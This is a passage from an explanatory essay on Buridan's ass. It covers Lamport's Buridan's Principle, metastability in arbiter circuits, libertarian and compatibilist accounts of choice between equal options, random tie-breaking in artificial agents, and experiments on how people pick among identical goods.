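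3. So as s moves smoothly from 0 to 1, A(s) also has to get from 0 to 1 without jumping.
4. Therefore some starting positions leave the robot between the chargers after an hour.

Because A(s) can't jump, these starts fill a small interval rather than a single point. The proof also works if the hour is replaced by a second or by the whole life of the battery.

Under the steering equation, long delays can be very rare. If robots start with every value of x between −1 and 1 equally often, about 26 in a million will not have reached 0.5 or −0.5 after 10 units of time, and about one in a billion after 20. Lamport explains the absence of dead donkeys in the same way, saying that the range of fatal positions is so small that nobody is likely to put a donkey in it, even on purpose.

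But waiting longer may not be possible. Lamport's example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing with no gates and must either cross before a train comes or wait for it to pass. A driver who reaches the crossing long before the train will cross, and one who gets there after the train has arrived will wait. If the car's position when the train arrives depends continuously on when the driver reached the crossing, some arrival times must put the car on the track. Lamport imagines such a driver starting to cross, hesitating, and switching between the brake and the accelerator.

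Lamport wrote *Buridan's Principle* in 1984, but it wasn't published for more than 25 years. In his notes on the paper, he recalls that one reviewer for *Science* thought it had "major philosophical importance" and another suspected "an elaborate joke".

#### Why a default doesn't help

Most people who hear of the principle suggest giving the machine a default, such as "if undecided, go left". Lamport answers that the machine must then decide whether it is undecided, which is another discrete decision about something that varies continuously.

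Suppose the robot's sensor records distances in whole metres. The left-hand charger is exactly 10 metres away, both chargers need 50 minutes, and the robot goes left if their scores are equal. An engineer slowly moves the right-hand charger closer.

| True distance to the right-hand charger | Distance recorded | Its score | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 m | 10 m | 40 | goes left by default |
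| 9.6 m | 10 m | 40 | goes left by default |
| 9.5 m | hovers between 10 m and 9 m | unsettled | may hesitate for any length of time |
| 9.4 m | 9 m | 41 | goes right |

At 10 metres, where the chargers are equal, the robot now turns left without trouble. The difficulty has moved to 9.5 metres, where the robot switches between the default and the ordinary rule. The engineer could add another default for when the sensor hovers, but then some circuit would have to decide whether the sensor was hovering. A timer fails for a similar reason. If the robot is to go left unless it has decided within ten seconds, it may be halfway through deciding when the ten seconds are up.

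Lamport found the same mistake in a 2008 newspaper article, which proposed settling very close elections with a coin toss to avoid lawsuits over the exact count. But lawyers could then argue over whether the result was close enough for a toss. Lamport admits that counting votes isn't quite a case of Buridan's Principle, since votes come in whole numbers.

#### Why noise doesn't help

Random noise inside a real machine does not rule out indecision. Lamport accepts that noise makes it impossible to trap a machine deliberately, just as tiny vibrations prevent anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. But if the ball lands on the edge by accident, a vibration is as likely to keep it there as to knock it off. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017), written in 1976, treats noise as one more unpredictable input. Noise changes which starting positions can leave the machine undecided,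 and nobody can tell in advance which these are, but some still exist.

A quantum device may also fail to decide in a fixed time, even though some quantum measurements seem to have only two possible results. Lamport considers a device that sends an electron past a magnet, which deflects it up or down into one of two detectors. To get an answer in a fixed time, the device must release the electron from within a limited space. By the uncertainty principle, the electron's speed then has no upper limit, so there is a small chance that it will pass the magnet too fast to be deflected into either detector. Lamport believes that every quantum device would fail in some such way, but he has no general proof.

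#### What does help

A designer can avoid the principle by giving up one of its assumptions. The robot can do without a deadline, like a driver who sees a tree in the middle of the road and stops before deciding which side to pass. The driver will never hit the tree, but might take a long time to decide. Someone who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can give up discreteness and have half of each. A robot can also ignore its input and always go left. It will never hesitate, but it will go left even when the left-hand charger is broken.

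### Circuits that hover between 0 and 1

Computer engineers met this problem long before philosophers noticed it. A computer often has to decide whether a signal from another device, such as a keyboard, arrived before or after a tick of its clock. Engineers call a circuit that makes such decisions an arbiter. If the arbiter represents 0 by zero volts and 1 by five volts, a signal that arrives very close to the tick can leave it at about 2.5 volts. One part of the computer may then read that voltage as 0 and another as 1.

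This hovering is called metastability. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (2011) compares it to a miniature golf trap with a hump between two resting places. A ball hit gently stays on the near side and one hit harder rolls to the far side, so some stroke in between should leave the ball on top of the hump.

Engineers took a long time to accept this. *Bisynchronous FIFOs and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) credits Chaney and Molnar with documenting the problem first, in 1973. By then it had made several commercial computers less reliable, according to *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem*. Lamport thinks that engineers had known about it in the 1950s and then forgotten it. Molnar recalled a reviewer who reasoned that the problem couldn't exist, because every expert would know about something so important and he, an expert, didn't.

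Lamport and Palais argued that continuity matters even though a circuit can only come to rest at 0 or 1, which many engineers had taken as a reason to ignore it. They compared what the circuit does over time instead of where it ends up. Two circuits that settle after an hour, one on 0 and the other on 1, may behave almost identically for the first 59 minutes. As the input changes smoothly from one that produces 0 to one that produces 1, the circuit's behaviour over time also changes without a jump. It can take longer and longer to settle on 0, then fail to settle at all, then settle on 1, at first very late and then sooner.

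*Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026) gives p·e^(−t/τ) as an upper limit on the chance that a circuit is still undecided after time t, where p is the chance that the signal arrives at an awkward moment and τ is a constant that depends on how quickly the circuit settles. The share of undecided robots fell in the same way, because both results come from the logarithmic law. Waiting 2.3τ longer cuts this limit to a tenth, so waiting 23τ makes it ten billion times smaller. Lamport reports that most computers deal with the problem by waiting a little, for example by responding to a signal after the third instruction from now instead of the next one. He adds that a clever test can still make an arbiter that normally takes a microsecond hang for milliseconds.

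According to *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026), no digital circuit can be guaranteed to avoid, resolve or even detect metastability. In some cases, engineers can build circuits that keep the uncertainty in a signal from growing as it passes through, but these circuits are generally vastly larger. They would also be of little use to the robot, which must eventually turn one way or the other.

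#### Branicky's bound

An arbiter is a box with two buttons that must report, within a fixed time, which one somebody pressed first. If the two presses are very close together, either answer will do, but the box must still give one. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* (Branicky, 1993) proves that no such box can exist if it is deterministic, behaves the same way every time, and has parts that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Allowing a third answer, such as "I don't know" or "flip a coin", doesn't help.

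The fastest possible box takes a time proportional to ln(1/ε), where ε is the gap between the two presses. Branicky described an idealised box that achieves this. Its internal value x starts at zero, rises while only one of the buttons is down, and falls while only the other is down. When both are down, x moves away from zero at a rate proportional to its distance from zero, as the robot's lean does, until it reaches 1 or −1. If both buttons go down at exactly the same moment, x stays at zero forever.

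Norton's dome doesn't satisfy Branicky's assumptions. A point-sized object released at rest a trillionth of a unit from the top would be half a unit away after about 2.9 units of time, and starting even closer would hardly delay it. But an object that started exactly at the top could stay there for any length of time, so even this impossible machine could not guarantee a decision by a deadline.

### Two problems that a tie can cause

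The symmetry proof and Buridan's Principle are easy to confuse because both end with a machine stuck between two options. The symmetry proof is about whether a deterministic machine can favour one side at all, and any asymmetry, such as a default in its code, lets it do so.

Buridan's Principle is about whether a machine can be sure to decide in time. It applies to machines biased toward one option as much as to symmetrical ones. If a robot is biased toward its left-hand charger, the positions where it can get stuck are closer to the right-hand one, but they still exist. These positions are not always ties. The robot with the whole-metre sensor chose without trouble when its chargers were equally far away, but got stuck when one was half a metre closer.

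A machine can also have the symmetry problem without the timing problem. The two identical robots that waited for each other at a single charger were stuck, even though their programs only need to handle whole numbers. Branicky notes that the arbiter problem doesn't arise when signals arrive in step with the clock. The computer then reads each signal only after it has settled, so its input is no longer continuous.

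A program that compares two stored scores of 40 and goes left by default therefore solves both problems, at least for that comparison. The problems remain in the sensors, which must turn continuous distances into whole numbers before the program can compare them.

### Can people hesitate without limit?

Lamport thinks the principle applies to people, and he suspects they sometimes die because of it. Nearly everyone has hesitated at a traffic light that has just turned yellow. Lamport found a psychology paper with a formula for how long people take to choose between two options, and the time went to infinity as the options became equal. The data fitted the formula perfectly, but the paper didn't mention the infinity, and its graph showed a curve with a maximum instead.

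Some philosophers have since applied the proof to everyday life. Someone who wants one of two dates can stand at any point between them, but taking one is a discrete decision, so the person cannot be guaranteed to have taken one by any given time. The same goes for deciding which way to step or what a speaker has just said. The philosophers conclude that nobody is certain to decide in time, and that responsibility for what we do may therefore differ from responsibility for what we fail to do. A driver who hesitated too long might have an excuse that a driver who deliberately drove onto the track would not have.

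Al-Ghazali thought it absurd that a man might gaze at two dates forever, and most later writers assumed that a healthy person within reach of food always eats. If Lamport is right, the person is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, to eat before starving. Free will could make this certain only if it allowed people to violate the continuity of nature.

The argument is weaker for people than for circuits. Its main premise is that a person's actions change continuously with the situation. Mathematicians can prove this for machines that obey certain ordinary equations, but Lamport and Palais knew of no such general result for systems that need more complicated equations, and the brain may well be such a system. They also leave open whether any real device must take an unlimited time, because their proof relies on a theory that is only approximately true, but they think it safe to conclude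 that a device will occasionally take much longer than usual. Nobody knows how often this happens to drivers, and Lamport says it could be once in an eon or once a year.

### The reply that dynamics made the choice

None of these explanations of how a tie ends mentions reasons or a will. That makes it tempting to say that the robot never chose the left-hand charger, because physics settled the matter:

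1. When the scores are equal, the robot's evaluation doesn't determine which way it turns.
2. Some asymmetry, perhaps a very small one, does determine it.
3. An agent chooses an option only if its own evaluation determines that it takes that option.
4. Therefore the robot did not choose to go left.

Abraham holds a similar view, since he wouldn't say that a creature chooses when its asymmetry sends it one way. For a deterministic robot, the first two premises are true. The third is harder to assess, because the asymmetry might be almost anything, and some asymmetries are much more plausibly the robot's own than others. A rough test is to move the robot to another room with two equal chargers and see whether it still turns left.

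A fixed rule passes this test easily. If the program contains "when scores are equal, go left", the robot will go left in any room, while a different model might go right. The rule is as much a part of how the robot makes decisions as the rule for scoring chargers. McCarthy's formula also has a fixed tie-break, which selects whichever action comes second. The rule can belong to the robot even though the engineer may have added it without thinking, just as left-handedness belongs to a person who didn't choose it.

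A stored state can be even more the robot's own. Suppose the robot remembers which charger it used last and breaks a tie by taking the other one, so that both wear out at the same rate. Two robots of the same model may then turn in opposite directions because they last used different chargers. Abraham is right that only a man's present state determines whether he can move at all. But if he goes right because he learned to as a child, the fact that he acquired this habit through his own life matters to whether the tie-break is his. The order in which an electrician installed the chargers is also a stored state, but it is less the robot's own because the robot did nothing to bring it about.

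Internal noise is harder to classify. Heat makes the voltages in the robot's circuits jitter, and when two scores are equal the jitter might settle the comparison. The jitter comes from inside the robot and is present in every room, but its direction varies, so the robot may turn left today and right tomorrow for reasons unrelated to its goals or memory. If an engineer designed the circuit to settle ties this way, then using noise is the robot's method, but turning left rather than right still reflects nothing about the robot.

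A tie settled by an outside disturbance has the weakest claim to be the robot's own choice. If a draught from a window nudges the robot to the left, any robot with the same steering would have gone left in that spot, and this one might go right in the next room. The robot's steering still contributes by amplifying the nudge. If the draught gives the robot a lean of 10⁻¹², the steering makes that lean 500 billion times larger by the time it reaches 0.5. A ball on a hill similarly magnifies a puff of wind, and nobody thinks the ball has chosen a valley. Unlike the ball, however, the robot was open to such a small nudge only because it had compared the chargers and found them equal. If their scores had been 41 and 40, its steering would have taken it to the higher-scoring charger despite the draught.

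So the reply from dynamics is convincing when a draught settles the tie, and fairly convincing when noise does. It is unconvincing when the robot goes left because of its own rule or memory. The dynamics are then the robot's program running, so "the dynamics did it" and "the robot did it" describe the same event.

#### Having a cause and being one's own

The reply also proves too much if it rests on the idea that an agent doesn't perform an act that has a physical cause. When the scores are 41 and 40, voltages in a circuit carry out the comparison and turn the wheels, just as they do in a tie. If that meant the robot wasn't the one turning, no robot would ever do anything, and neither would people if they are physical too.

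Borsboom explains that the Scottish philosopher David Hume distinguished "liberty of spontaneity", which is acting according to one's own will, from "liberty of indifference", which is the absence of necessity and causes. A person can have the first without the second. A woman who reaches for one of two identical mugs may take the one on the right because she is right-handed, and she still takes it herself. If somebody had knocked her elbow so that her hand landed on the left-hand mug, that would not have been her own act, even if she was happy to keep the mug.

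Hume's distinction is harder to apply to ties, however. Acting according to one's own will is easy to understand when a person prefers one option, but the woman wants a mug and doesn't care which. Taking the right-hand mug satisfies her will, but her will doesn't explain why she took that one. A compatibilist can say that this is enough, because she did what she wanted and the action came from her, not from a knock on the elbow. The same is true of the robot with a fixed rule, if a robot can be said to want to charge.

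Incompatibilists will not accept this, because they object to any cause, inside or outside the agent, that allows only one outcome. In a deterministic world, the woman could not have taken the other mug, given her handedness, and the robot could not have gone to the other charger, given its rule. But incompatibilists have the same objection to a robot that goes to the better of two chargers, so it gives them no special reason to doubt the robot's freedom in a tie.

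## Whether a random tie-break would make the choice free

An engineer could meet part of the incompatibilists' demand by replacing the robot's fixed tie-break with a chance event. Suppose that whenever two chargers have equal scores, a chip inside the robot fires a single photon at a half-silvered mirror. The robot goes left if the photon passes through and right if it bounces off. Suppose also that nothing in the earlier state of the world determines which happens. A robot that turned left could then have turned right in exactly the same circumstances, which was impossible with the fixed tie-break.

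Libertarians think free will requires an open possibility of this kind, but they do not think it is enough. In *Libertarianism*, the American philosopher Mark Balaguer (2023) imagines Martians who control all of a man's decisions remotely. Adding some chance to the link between the Martians and the man would not make him free. Balaguer therefore requires a free decision to be undetermined, and the indeterminism must help make it the person's own. Someone whose desires settled every decision with a probability of 0.9999999 would not be free in the libertarian sense, because the tiny remaining chance would contribute nothing to making the decisions their own.

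### Why libertarians care about ties

Chance is usually a bad way to decide. If one charger scores 41 and the other 40, a robot that picks at random will lose half a point per trip on average. People seem to have the same problem. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), a reply to two recent defenders of libertarian free will, asks why anyone would rationally want the power to do something other than what their own character, desires and deliberation determine. Such a power seems to separate a person from her choice.

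This question is much less troubling in a tie. When a person's character, desires and deliberation favor two options equally, she can take either without acting against them. Even if chance settles which one she takes, she can give a good reason for it. Libertarians who want to show that an undetermined choice can be rational therefore often start with cases in which the reasons are evenly balanced.

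### Torn decisions

Balaguer's main example is the torn decision, in which a person has reasons for more than one option, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. Balaguer thinks people make several such decisions a day, such as choosing between eggs and cereal for breakfast. Some are more serious, as when someone must decide by a deadline whether to accept a good job in a city she dislikes. Because he defines these decisions by how they feel, we can know that people make them even if we don't know whether anything determines the result.

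Balaguer holds that a torn decision is fully free only if it is "wholly undetermined". At the moment of choice, the real probabilities of the tied options must be roughly even, as the person's reasons suggest, and nothing else may significantly influence which she takes. He thinks the decision can still be partly free if a hidden influence makes one option more likely without determining the result.

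In *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question*, Balaguer discusses Ralph, who makes a torn decision to have chocolate ice cream. Balaguer assumes that this decision is an event in Ralph's brain. He argues that if it is wholly undetermined, then it is a conscious, intentional choice that comes from Ralph's reasons, and nothing outside his conscious reasons and thought influences which option he takes. Ralph therefore made the choice and nothing made him do it, which Balaguer thinks is enough for Ralph to control it. On this account, indeterminism rules out hidden causes that would take away Ralph's control, but does not create that control.

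The robot's chip does not satisfy these conditions. In Ralph's case, the undetermined event is the conscious choice itself, while in the robot's it is a particle of light meeting a mirror, which then causes the turn. If a surgeon put the same chip into Ralph's head to settle his torn decisions, it would be the kind of outside influence that Balaguer wants to exclude.

The robot's tie is also the wrong kind for Balaguer's argument. He separates torn decisions from Buridan's-ass decisions, in which the options are more or less indistinguishable and so the agent doesn't feel torn. The woman who could not rank nursing above teaching might make a torn decision, but a shopper choosing between two identical cans makes a Buridan's-ass decision. Even if Balaguer is right about her, it does not follow that the shopper's pick is free in the same sense.

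Balaguer thinks there is no good evidence for or against torn decisions being wholly undetermined, so he does not claim to know that anyone is free in this way. He thinks feeling free doesn't settle the question, because we can't detect subatomic indeterminism by intuition.

### Self-forming actions

The American philosopher Robert Kane sets a stricter requirement for free will than Balaguer does. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) holds that free will requires "ultimate responsibility", the power to be the ultimate originator of at least some of one's own purposes. Most of what people do follows from the character they already have. Kane thinks they are responsible for that character only if some of their earlier acts helped to form it and were not determined by what came before. He calls these acts self-forming actions.

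In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to go on to her meeting. Kane describes her as making two efforts of will at once, one toward each choice, and each effort gets in the way of the other. Which effort will succeed is undetermined. But she has her own reasons for both, so whichever way she decides, she will have done something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts. Information Philosopher, a website about free will, explains that Kane calls this "dual rational control" and thinks it allows her to take responsibility for either result.

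Kane's definition of a self-forming action requires that it be undetermined. People certainly make torn decisions, but it is an open question whether any of these are undetermined, and therefore whether anybody has ever performed a self-forming action.

A robot between two identical chargers doesn't satisfy Kane's conditions even if a truly random chip breaks the tie. The robot has one motive, to recharge, and both chargers serve it equally well. Going left doesn't strengthen one side of its character against another, the way stopping to help might for Kane's businesswoman.

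### The luck objection

Van Inwagen, like other libertarians, believes that people have free will, but he calls it a mystery because he cannot see how an undetermined act could be anything but luck. In his replay argument, also called the rollback argument, a woman named Alice is deciding whether to lie, and her choice is undetermined. God returns the universe to the moment before she chooses and lets events run again, many times.

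Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* reprints the passage with van Inwagen's imagined results. After about a hundred replays, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. After about a thousand, the figures are 493 and 508. Van Inwagen thinks anyone watching would become convinced that the next result was a matter of chance. Since the next replay is no different from Alice's original decision, he concludes that her original decision must have been a matter of chance too.

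Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, separates the steps of the argument, which are roughly these:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the share of lies will almost certainly settle towards some fixed number as the replays continue.
2. If it would, then her lying had a definite probability before she chose.
3. An act that has a definite probability beforehand is not free.
4. Therefore, if her choice is undetermined, it is not free.

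The argument is very persuasive when applied to the robot. If the moment when its scores tie were replayed 1,000 times, it would go left about 500 times. If that set of 1,000 replays were repeated many times, about 95% of the totals would fall between 469 and 531. The robot's goals, scores, list and memory are the same at the start of every replay, and so is the state of the chip, so nothing about the robot or the chip explains why it went left on replay 412 and right on replay 413. The even odds explain why the total is near 500, but they don't explain any single turn.

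Libertarians will say that a person differs from a robot with a chip. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, challenges them to explain how. He imagines a machine called the Randomizer. When Clara turns its key, it lights either a red or a white lamp, with equal probability. It may be up to Clara whether a lamp comes on, but not which one.

Turning the key also commits Clara to a bet, and she is undecided about it. Scientists have secretly put a smaller randomizer in her head that works only half the time. When it works, it scrambles the signals in her brain and makes her equally likely to turn the key or leave it. When it fails, she decides by her own undetermined deliberation, which also happens to give even odds. Shabo argues that somebody who watched hundreds of replays would find no source of power over her choice that Clara had when the device failed but lacked when it worked.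 He concludes that her ordinary choice seems no more up to her than the colour of the lamp.

Shabo grants that Clara may act on her own reasons only when the device fails. But she has reasons on both sides, and acting on one set doesn't show that the choice between them was up to her.

### What the replies have to assume

Balaguer rejects the replay argument. He thinks that if Ralph is torn, we should expect him to choose each option in about half the replays, and that Ralph makes the choice every time. If Ralph always took the chocolate, we would have more reason to suspect that something else was making him take it, since his conscious reasons don't favour it.

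That is a good answer to anyone who thinks varied results prove Ralph isn't the one choosing. But the replays don't show that he controls the result either, because a random event that made the decision for him would produce the same even split. Balaguer must assume that Ralph's conscious choice gives him control simply by being the event that settles the matter. Other libertarians think control also requires Ralph himself to cause one option to win rather than the other. Balaguer replies that the kind of control he describes is still worth having, even if it isn't the only kind people might want. Freedom from other people's interference is certainly worth having, but it gives Ralph no more say over which way his decision goes.

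Kane's reply depends on what the person was trying to do. Suppose a woman struggles with a tight jar lid, and it is undetermined whether her grip will hold. If the lid comes off, she has opened the jar, and we don't call it an accident. Kane thinks the businesswoman is in a similar position, except that she is trying to do two things and will succeed at one of them.

To use this reply, Kane must assume that people in such conflicts really make two opposing efforts at once. According to the philosopher Neil Campbell, some critics find it incoherent to try to do two incompatible things. Others object that making both efforts would make the agent responsible for too much, since she also tried to do the thing she didn't do. Campbell also describes critics who want an explanation of why she made this choice rather than the other, and critics who think Kane has put the indeterminism in the wrong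 place.

Kane also needs the woman to be responsible for the motives behind her efforts. If that responsibility comes from earlier self-forming actions, she can't have acquired it that way before her first one. Fiorello (2025) tries to meet the luck objection by combining Kane's theory with the view that a person's identity is a kind of life story. A choice that began as luck might later become part of who she is, but the objection is about whether it was hers when she made it.

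### Pseudo-random numbers and physical chance

Most programs that seem to toss a coin do nothing of the kind. They use a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed formula that turns a stored number into the next one. A very small generator might use this rule:

```
next number = remainder when (5 × current number + 3) is divided by 16
```

If the stored number is 7, the formula gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The next numbers are 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15. A robot that goes left when the number is below 8 would turn left, left, right, right, right, left, right and right. After 16 ties it would have gone each way eight times, and the sequence would start again. Practical generators have far longer cycles and less obvious patterns. An observer who didn't know the stored number would find it very hard to distinguish a robot using one of these generators from a robot with a light chip,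 but anyone who knew the number could predict every turn.

Replaying the choice would distinguish the two robots. If an engineer restores all of the first robot's memory, including the stored number, before each of 1,000 runs, the robot will make the same turn every time. If the light chip is truly random, the robot that uses it will still split its turns about evenly, no matter how exactly the engineer restores its earlier state.

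For a compatibilist, this difference can hardly matter to freedom, because both robots turn left without preferring left, and both would go to a better charger if there were one. An incompatibilist has to say it matters, because only the robot with the light chip could have gone the other way in exactly the same circumstances.

It is uncertain whether even that robot could have. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for events like the one at the mirror, but Balaguer points out that hidden facts might still determine the results. He thinks there is no good evidence for or against this. If such facts exist, the light chip works like a generator whose stored number nobody can read. Whether people are free when they make torn decisions would be uncertain in the same way. Libertarians can accept this, as Balaguer does, because a condition for freedom can be real even if nobody can tell whether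 people meet it.

Even if the robot's chip really is undetermined, it is unclear what the robot gains. Suppose the engineer replaces its generator with a light chip overnight. The robot can now go right where it would have had to go left, but its goals, memory and scoring rule have no more influence over a tie than before. If its earlier turns were unfree because it lacked control over them, the new chip has not made its turns any freer.

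The neurobiologist Björn Brembs (2013), in *Flashback*, suggests that the source of the variation matters little in brains too. He thinks brains can amplify tiny disturbances into large differences in behaviour, whether they come from quantum events or from ordinary noise such as heat. Quantum events must contribute something, but he says there isn't enough data to tell how much.

### Building chance into an artificial agent

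#### Sanchis's three stages

The simplest proposal for a machine with chance inside it comes from the French computer scientist Eric Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*. He says an agent has free will if, having made a predictable choice, it can immediately make another at random. The process has three stages:

1. A fixed rule selects one of the available options.
2. A switch either lets this choice stand or calls it into question. The agent may know little or nothing about what triggers the switch.
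3. If the switch calls the choice into question, the agent selects at random from all the options, plus the option of doing nothing.

In Sanchis's example, an agent has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives in rain, cycles under a grey sky, and walks in nice weather. One sunny day its rule selects walking, but the switch intervenes, and the agent chooses at random among walking, cycling, driving and staying where it is.

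Sanchis contrasts his model with older two-stage models of free will, in which an agent generates possibilities, sometimes with the help of chance, and then chooses one without chance. He includes McCarthy's theory among these and objects that it gives free will to an ordinary chess program. His own model doesn't, but it would if an engineer made the program occasionally play a random move instead of its best one, a change that would mainly make it play worse.

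To apply the model to the robot, we first need a default that settles the tie, say in favour of left. If the switch intervenes on one trip in ten, and the robot then chooses with equal probability between left, right and nothing, it will go right on about 3% of trips and stay put on another 3%. The switch also operates when there is no tie, so the robot will sometimes go to the worse of two chargers. Sanchis regards the quality of the random numbers as secondary, so a pseudo-random generator would be enough. His model therefore doesn't provide the indeterminism that libertarians require or give the robot any control over how the tie ends.

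A two-stage model could make the same tie unpredictable without a random choice at the end. If the robot listed its chargers in random order and then picked the first one with the top score, its choice would depend on chance even though the final step followed a fixed rule.

#### Projective simulation

The physicist Hans Briegel designed an agent that uses chance throughout its thinking. Briegel (2012), in *On creative machines and the physical origins of freedom*, says that it has a primitive kind of creativity and freedom although every part of it obeys physical law. His method, called projective simulation, stores fragments of the agent's experience as "clips" in a network:

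1. Something the agent senses activates one clip.
2. The activity jumps at random to a connected clip, then to another, and so on. Stronger connections make a jump more likely.
3. When the activity reaches a clip that triggers an action, the agent acts.
4. If the action brings a reward, every connection along the path to it becomes stronger.

The agent can also alter and combine its clips at random, so before it acts it can simulate episodes that never happened. The variations are random, but the agent's memory makes some of them much more likely than others to lead to action.

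Suppose the sight of two chargers activates a clip with two connections, one leading to a left turn and the other to a right turn, each with a strength of 1. The probability of a jump along either connection is proportional to its strength, and every successful charge adds 1 to the connection that led to it. At first, the robot is equally likely to turn left or right. If it goes left and charges, its probability of going left next time is 2/3, and after three successful left turns in a row it is 4/5. An identical robot that started with a few right turns could develop the opposite habit. If the right-hand charger were broken, only left turns would be rewarded, and the robot would eventually go left almost every time.

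Briegel and Müller (2025), in *Projective Simulation in Action*, treat indeterminism as a key resource for agency. They have used the model to answer the replay argument. They accept that the agent might act differently in a replay, and that nothing explains why the activity in its memory made one jump rather than another. But they deny that the agent's choice is merely a matter of chance, because the odds of each jump reflect what the agent has done and learned, and the jumps are part of how its memory works.

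This is a better answer than adding a random chip, and it works best once the agent has relevant history. If a robot goes left with a probability of 4/5 because it has often charged there, those odds are plainly its own. When it first encounters two equal chargers, its memory favours neither side, and the result is as much a matter of luck as it would be with the chip. Briegel and Müller themselves say that when an agent uses chance only to break a tie, we may credit it with using chance but not with the particular result.

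Even with uneven odds, a critic can multiply the probabilities along each path that ends in a left turn and add the results to get a single probability of going left. The critic can then repeat the replay argument. Briegel and Müller allow that this calculation is possible for the simplest version of their agent, but think it leaves out the process that makes the action the agent's own. Their model shows how an agent's history can make the odds its own, but it doesn't give the agent a further power to decide which way a particular jump goes.

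They also expect the agent to behave much the same in most situations if its jumps depend on pseudo-random numbers. Its memory would then shape its habits just as well in a deterministic machine, so compatibilists can also use this answer to the luck objection.

### Undetermined without being random

Van Inwagen's argument treats an undetermined choice as having definite odds, like a coin toss. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, thinks it is a mistake to assume that whatever is not determined is random. An event is random, in his sense, if each possible result has a probability. Computer scientists often consider sets of possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Someone who writes a sorting program, for instance, wants it to work on any list a user enters, and needn't assume anything about how likely each list is. The choices of the hostile scheduler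 in the dining philosophers problem were also neither fixed in advance nor random.

One of Aaronson's students objected that we could find the probabilities by running the same choice many times and counting the results. Aaronson asked in reply what happens if, as in real life, nobody can repeat the trial. Later, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he used the name "Knightian freedom" for physical unpredictability that goes beyond probability.

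Buchak goes further and argues that even an endless series of replays might not reveal a probability. Alice could lie once, tell the truth the next 9 times, lie the next 90 times, tell the truth the next 900 times, and so on. The share of lies would swing forever between about 1/11 and 10/11. Van Inwagen thinks such a result is very unlikely because, by the law of large numbers, repeated trials almost certainly settle towards the true probability. But that law applies only to events that have a probability, and he was trying to prove that Alice's choice has one. Pruss (2022) also lists a proportion that never settles as a possible result, along with one that settles between 0 and 1 and a series in which every choice is the same.

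This is a strong objection to the first premise of the replay argument as it applies to people. It doesn't apply to the robot, because its engineer gave it a chip with even odds. Replacing the chip with a device whose results had no probabilities wouldn't help, because the robot still couldn't influence which way the device sent it. The comparison with a coin wouldn't apply to a person whose choices had no probabilities, but a libertarian would still have to explain what gave that person control over them.

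## What people, animals and language models do with identical options

Al-Ghazali's opponents thought a thirsty man could take one of two equal glasses only if something favoured it, for instance if it stood nearer to his right hand. Psychologists have since recorded thousands of picks between identical things. Position and the hand people reach with often affect which thing they take, though people seldom notice either influence.

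### Identical goods on a shelf

In a test they described in 1977, the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They presented the test as a consumer survey. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. When Nisbett and Wilson asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

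*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the common view that we can't trust our own sense of how we decide. It argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, whereas critics have tested whether people know what caused that process. Even if this is right, introspection can't show a shopper that nothing determined her choice, because she would have to know about the causes to rule them out.

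It is also unclear whether the people choosing thought the stockings were equally good. Nisbett and Wilson asked which pair was best, so a woman who pointed to the right-hand pair may have come to believe that it was better made. If so, like Chislenko's man who wrongly thinks that one of two identical dates is tastier, she had a reason for her choice, though a mistaken one.

Supermarkets are a better test because shoppers there don't have to say which item is best. For *Choices from Identical Options* (1995), Nicholas Christenfeld counted how many items shoppers in southern California had taken from each row of the same product, and found that they preferred the middle. He found the same preference in a public restroom with four identical stalls, where people chose one of the middle two 60% of the time. But when people had to choose between routes with the same length and number of turns,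 they tended to take the first or the last one. Christenfeld suggested that all these habits may save mental effort.

Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in three Japanese stores and found a different pattern.

| Rows of the product | Share taken from each row in Japan, left to right | Share from the middle in Japan | Share from the middle in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30%, 34%, 36% | 34% | 52% |
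| 4 | 21%, 23%, 27%, 29% | 50% | 71% |

The Japanese shoppers took from the middle about as often as expected by chance, with a slight bias toward the right. The bias was much stronger at a university cafeteria with three bins of identical chopsticks. The researchers estimated from photographs that customers took an average of 66 pairs from the left bin, 86 from the middle and 129 from the right.

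#### Why position matters

Nakajima and colleagues think most of the shoppers favored items on the right because they were right-handed. An earlier experiment by Nakajima's group supports this. Participants visited a mock shop believing that the researchers were studying how their bodies reacted to merchandise. Each wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to use the other hand without being told to. The shelves held four identical copies of each product.

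| Hand used | Far left | Centre left | Centre right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8% | 8% | 22% | 62% |
| Left | 63% | 17% | 13% | 7% |

A cuff unrelated to the goods almost exactly reversed the pattern. Al-Ghazali's opponents were therefore right that nearness to a hand can matter. They also believed that some such cause must settle every pick. The experiment doesn't show this, since more than a third of the items people took with their right hand came from elsewhere on the shelf.

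Handedness can't be the full explanation, because Californians preferred the middle. In *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, Maya Bar-Hillel (2015) proposed that things in the middle are usually easier to reach, physically or in thought. In *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016) replied that people also prefer the middle of a computer screen or a sheet of paper, where reaching hardly matters. They think people follow a rule of thumb that the best things are in the middle.

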